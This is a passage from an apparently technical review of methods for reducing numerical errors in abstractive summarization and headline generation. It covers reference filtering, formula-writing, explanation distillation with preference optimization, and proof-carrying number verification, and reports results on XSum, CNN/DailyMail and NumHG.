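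They first measured how often existing models make errors when predicting a number. Each model received the article and the reference summary up to a number, and failed if it gave a higher probability to another number from the article than to the reference number. BART failed on 31.6% of the numbers in XSum and 23.8% of those in CNN/DailyMail. T5 failed on 43.4% and 31.9%, respectively. Some of the XSum failures were unavoidable because the article doesn't support the reference number. Unsupported references are rarer in CNN/DailyMail, so the failures there are better evidence that models often favour the wrong number even when the preceding words are correct.

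FRSUM reduced T5's circumstance errors, which are mainly numerical, from 14.5 to 8 per 100 summaries on CNN/DailyMail and from 27 to 22.5 on XSum. It did not reduce errors that bring in content from outside the article. This result would be expected if there are two causes, because FRSUM's penalty affects only how the model chooses among items in the article and does not address unsupported content in the reference summaries.

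However, with only 100 summaries per dataset, both reductions in circumstance errors could be due to chance. The models' results on the test that FRSUM trains for also changed little. On CNN/DailyMail, T5's combined failure rate for names and numbers fell only from 37.5% to 36.4%, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of almost half in circumstance errors. The training changed both the encoder and the decoder, so even a firm result would not show which of them had caused the errors.

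### Removing unsupported references

If models invent facts because their references contain unsupported ones, removing those references should help. Nan and colleagues tested this by deleting any reference sentence that contained a name missing from the article, which removed about a third of XSum's training pairs, and then training BART on the rest. The share of names in its summaries that also occurred in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.2 points. These figures are averages over five training runs that varied little, so the effect is reliable.

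This result is good evidence that training data causes invented names, but the filter did not check dates and numerals. Filtering may well reduce invented numbers too, since the training objective rewards both kinds of error, but the experiment didn't test that. After filtering, every name in the training references had a match in its article, yet 1.8% of the names in BART's summaries still had none. Pre-training or decoding may have introduced these names.

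Matsumaru and colleagues filtered their training data for unsupported facts of all kinds. They trained a classifier to judge whether a source supports its headline and removed the pairs that failed, which left 71% of the English data and 49% of the Japanese. To restore the original size, they had a model write new headlines for the discarded sources and added these pairs to the training set. They also kept the digits in the English data, which earlier work had replaced with #, so their models could learn to write actual figures.

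| Training data | Headlines supported, by classifier (English) | Truthful, by human judge (English) | Truthful, by human judge (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 85.8% | 77.1% | 89.9% |
| Filtered | 91.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Filtered, with new headlines added | 93.6% | 85.3% | 92.7% |

The human figures come from one judge and 109 headlines per language. The improvement was nine headlines in English and three in Japanese, so chance could explain either. The classifier scored far more headlines, but it had also selected the training data, so a model trained on that data would be expected to score well. The human test measured the combined effect of the filter and the added headlines. By the classifier's count, filtering alone produced about three quarters of the English gain.

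None of these columns measures numerical accuracy separately. In one printed example, the source sentence reports that militants killed five men, and the unfiltered model's headline adds "in Kashmir". The filtered model's headline leaves out the place. Both headlines have the right number, so the example counts as an improvement in truthfulness even though numerical accuracy did not change.

Filtering references by numbers would need more care than filtering them by names. A program that deleted every reference whose numeral does not occur in the article would also delete "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35". On NumHG, it would remove most of the 35% of headlines whose number requires more than copying, leaving few training examples of addition, rounding or conversion. An entailment classifier could in principle keep such headlines, but smaller classifiers have trouble with sums.

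Every filter also removes training examples. The entailment filter in *mFACE* would cut the 1,313 Scottish Gaelic examples to 557. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) corrects unsupported references instead of discarding them. In that study, a strict filter left about 6,000 references, whereas revision kept about 45,000. About 97% or 98% of the entities in the revised references occurred in the source, depending on the style of revision, compared with 60% in the originals. Revision could change an unsupported "10 injured" to "about a dozen injured", which would teach the model to be as vague as the source.

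### Writing a formula before the number

To write a sum such as 35 directly, a model must find 19 and 16, decide to add them and work out the result before it writes anything. *hinoki at SemEval-2024 Task 7* (Crum and Bethard, 2024) divides this work between two models. The first reads an article and a headline with a blank, and writes a formula in NumHG's notation, such as Add(19,16). The second sees only the formula and writes the answer. In one example, a fund for three girls has raised $222,000, and the headline begins "$____K Raised for Kids". The first model should write Paraphrase(222,000,K), and the second should write 222.

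With Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further on written instructions, the two-step method correctly filled in 90.2% of the blanks in the validation data. A single model that wrote the number directly filled in 88.6% correctly. The two-step method improved two other versions of T5 by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Crum and Bethard conclude that the extra step did not significantly improve the results. The two-step Flan-T5 system scored 88% on the competition's test set.

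In their error analysis, between two thirds and three quarters of the system's errors followed a wrong formula. In one, the first model wrote a formula that subtracted 1974 from 2018 instead of from 2014. The first model wrote the right formula for 82% of the items, and the second gave the right answer to 96% of those. Even a perfect calculator in place of the second model would have corrected only the remaining 4% of those, or about 3% of all items.

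The 82% understates how often the first model reached the right number, because about half of the formulas counted as wrong still led to it. Some were only written differently, such as Add(Trans(four),22) for Add(22,Trans(four)). Others got the number in a different way. In one case, the annotated formula divides 268 by 30 and rounds the result to 9, but the model copied a 9. The model's formula shows that it didn't do the division.

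The 96% doesn't show that the second model could do arithmetic, though. Arithmetic makes up only about 5% of NumHG, so a model could fail at most of it and still answer 96% of the items correctly by copying and converting numbers. An external calculator makes the arithmetic itself reliable, because a program can compute Add(19,16) exactly, as the program that checked NumHG's annotations did, but it can't detect wrong inputs to the formula. A T5 system with a calculator reached 94% in the same competition, but it differed from the Flan-T5 system in other ways, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to the calculator alone.

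### Writing out the topic, the entities and the reasoning

In the fill-in-the-blank task, the headline shows what to count. A model writing a whole headline must choose this itself, and Qian and colleagues designed their method, TEN, to help with both the choice and the calculation. The system writes out the topic, entities and numerical reasoning (hence TEN) before it writes the headline.

The training has three steps:

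1. GPT-4o, the teacher, writes an explanation for each training article. It names the topic that the headline should focus on, lists the entities and numbers in the article, and explains how to get the headline's number. The teacher sees the journalist's headline with the number hidden, and receives the correct number separately as a hint.
2. One copy of Mistral-7B learns to write such explanations from the article alone.
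3. A second copy learns to write the headline from the article and the teacher's explanation.

For a new article, the first copy writes an explanation and the second turns it into a headline. In one published example, a competing method left an Australian tourist out of the death toll, while TEN correctly added the tourist to the three Tibetans who died.

Qian and colleagues then removed parts of the explanation to find out which ones mattered. The table gives numeral accuracy for Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1, another open model of similar size. The last row shows results with preference optimization added, which is further training on pairs of better and worse explanations.

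| What the model writes before the headline | NumHG, Mistral (%) | NumHG, Llama (%) | XSum, Mistral (%) | XSum, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.33 | 70.71 | 30.41 | 29.35 |
| Topic and entities | 74.04 | 73.80 | 35.58 | 36.51 |
| Numbers and reasoning | 75.55 | 74.86 | 31.71 | 32.02 |
| All of these | 76.24 | 76.06 | 37.69 | 36.76 |
| All of these, with preference optimization | 77.20 | 77.89 | 39.07 | 37.51 |

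Numerical reasoning helped somewhat more than the topic and entities on NumHG, but the topic and entities helped far more on XSum. Both models show the same pattern. This fits the idea that many mismatches begin with the choice of what to report. For example, a correct count of the injured is of little help if the model is going to write about an arrest.

The two kinds of help also overlap. With Mistral on NumHG, the topic and entities alone added 3.7 points and the numerical reasoning alone added 5.2, but together they added 5.9, less than the sum of 8.9. Either one could lead the model to the same number, since an explanation of how to count the injured officers also reveals that the headline is about them. So the ablation can't cleanly separate errors caused by choosing the wrong topic from those caused by calculating incorrectly.

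A result from NCL_NLP, the method of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, complicates the explanation for XSum. NCL_NLP also trains a model on a teacher's explanations, which, according to Qian and colleagues, cover only how to obtain the number. Yet it reached 36.76% on XSum with Mistral-7B, five percentage points more than TEN with numerical reasoning alone. Its less structured explanations may mention the topic in passing, or some other detail of the training may account for the difference.

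The teacher's hint is a problem when the article doesn't support the reference number. GPT-4o still has to explain how to reach that number, so it may produce reasoning that only seems to lead there. A student trained on such explanations could learn to justify a guess. Qian and colleagues manually reviewed the five explanations used as examples for the teacher, but they don't report checking how many of the others followed from the source articles.

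Some evidence suggests that the higher numeral accuracy on XSum did not make the summaries more faithful. Qian and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the outputs for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. On XSum, BART scored 2.92 and TEN 2.91, although TEN matched almost ten percentage points more of the reference numbers. On NumHG, where the references are better supported, consistency rose from 4.36 for BART to 4.72 for TEN. The ratings are only a rough guide because they cover all facts, not only numbers, and come from a language model. But they fit the suspicion that some of TEN's extra matches on XSum are lucky guesses.

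### Preferring the right numeral

The preference optimization in TEN uses a method called direct preference optimization. It trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, by minimizing

−log σ(β [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the pairs count. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

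Training a model to prefer one headline over another could correct the equal weighting of tokens in ordinary training. If the pair is "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" and "Mexico Gunmen Kill 19", the terms for the first three words cancel, and nearly all the training signal comes from the number. If the headlines also differ in wording, the model learns to favor the preferred headline's wording too.

NP-Problem, the system of Rajpoot and Chukamphaeng, applies this directly to headlines, ranking the journalist's headline above its own when the numbers differ. TEN applies it to explanations. For each training article, it samples up to 15 explanations and writes a headline from each. It ranks explanations higher when they lead to the journalist's number and when their wording is closer to the teacher's. The next table compares the methods, all of which Qian and colleagues ran on Mistral-7B.

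| Method | Numeral accuracy, NumHG (%) | ROUGE-1, NumHG | Numeral accuracy, XSum (%) | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on headlines only | 70.33 | 51.27 | 30.41 | 47.37 |
| NP-Problem | 74.57 | 49.24 | 30.15 | 46.32 |
| NCL_NLP | 74.94 | 50.03 | 36.76 | 45.17 |
| TEN | 77.20 | 51.14 | 39.07 | 46.63 |

NP-Problem beat ordinary training by 4.2 points on NumHG but did not beat it on XSum. The gain on NumHG suggests that a model can have the information needed to write the journalist's number and still give another number higher probability, since the preference stage adds no new information about the test articles. The lack of gain on XSum would be expected if many of the reference numbers are missing from the articles, because training a model to prefer such a number does not teach it which number to write for a new article. XSum also provided only half as many training examples,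 which may have contributed.

TEN beats NP-Problem on NumHG because it copies numbers more accurately. It made about 92 fewer errors on Copy items but only about 86 fewer overall, because NP-Problem did better on most of the rarer operations. Writing out the topic and entities therefore seems to help a model choose which number to copy more than it helps with arithmetic. Adding preference optimization to TEN raised scores by 0.75 to 1.83 points. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but scores rose in all four comparisons.

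Both systems reward a headline for agreeing with the journalist's rather than for being supported by the article. NP-Problem would treat a correct headline about the 16 people killed in Ciudad Madero as a rejected example, just like one with an invented death toll. This may help explain its low human ratings at SemEval. Better pairs would contrast a supported number with an unsupported one in otherwise identical headlines. HERMAN's method of swapping quantities could generate such pairs if the original number was supported.

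### Checking numbers before the reader sees them

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) checks a model's numbers before they are displayed, without changing the model. A database supplies a set of claims, each with an identifier, a value, a unit, and the value's indicator, place and period. The model must attach a claim's identifier to each number it takes from the data. A separate program then compares the number with the claim and marks the number if they agree. A number without an identifier appears unmarked, and one that fails the comparison gets a warning.

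The rule for agreement can require an exact match, which suits drug doses, or it can allow rounding, changes of scale such as K for thousands, or a margin of error if the text contains a word like "about". In the worked example, a user asks how much the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The database has 5.69201612823412% and the model writes 5.69%. The exact rule produces a warning here, although any reader would accept the rounded figure.

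The rounding rule has the opposite weakness. It rounds both numbers and accepts them if the results agree. When rounding to whole numbers, it would accept 6.4% for 5.7%, because both round to 6. Rounding only the database's value, to the precision the model used, would be safer.

Solatorio proves that a number can receive the mark only if it agrees with the claim it cites. Only the display program can add the mark, so the model can't fake it by writing a tick. Neither guarantee covers the sentence around the number. If the model wrote that Philippine unemployment was 5.7% and attached the identifier for an economic growth figure of 5.7%, the number would pass, and a reader could notice the mistake only by opening the details behind the mark. The method also doesn't yet cover numbers derived from several claims, and Solatorio doesn't report how often models attach the correct identifiers.

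News summaries would be harder than databases because an article doesn't come with a list of claims. A program would first have to extract them, including which attack killed 19 people and where the 55 bodies were. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 55" would still get a mark if the model cited the claim about the mine, while "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" would get one only if the program could also verify sums.

Another option is to keep the model from writing the digits. Solatorio describes SymGen, a 2024 method in which a model includes explicit references to the underlying data in its text. If a program fills in each value from its reference, the model can't change a digit while copying, but it can still refer to the wrong value.

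These identifiers could also help researchers find the cause of an error. If a model cites the claim about the rehabilitation centre but writes 18, it selected the right fact but failed to copy the value. If it cites the mine and writes 55, it copied the value correctly but selected the wrong fact. Researchers can seldom distinguish these errors from an ordinary headline, but with identifiers they could count each kind without access to the model's internal vectors. However, a model might cite one claim and take its number from another, so researchers would need to test the identifiers by changing a value in the data and checking whether the number in the headline changes with it.
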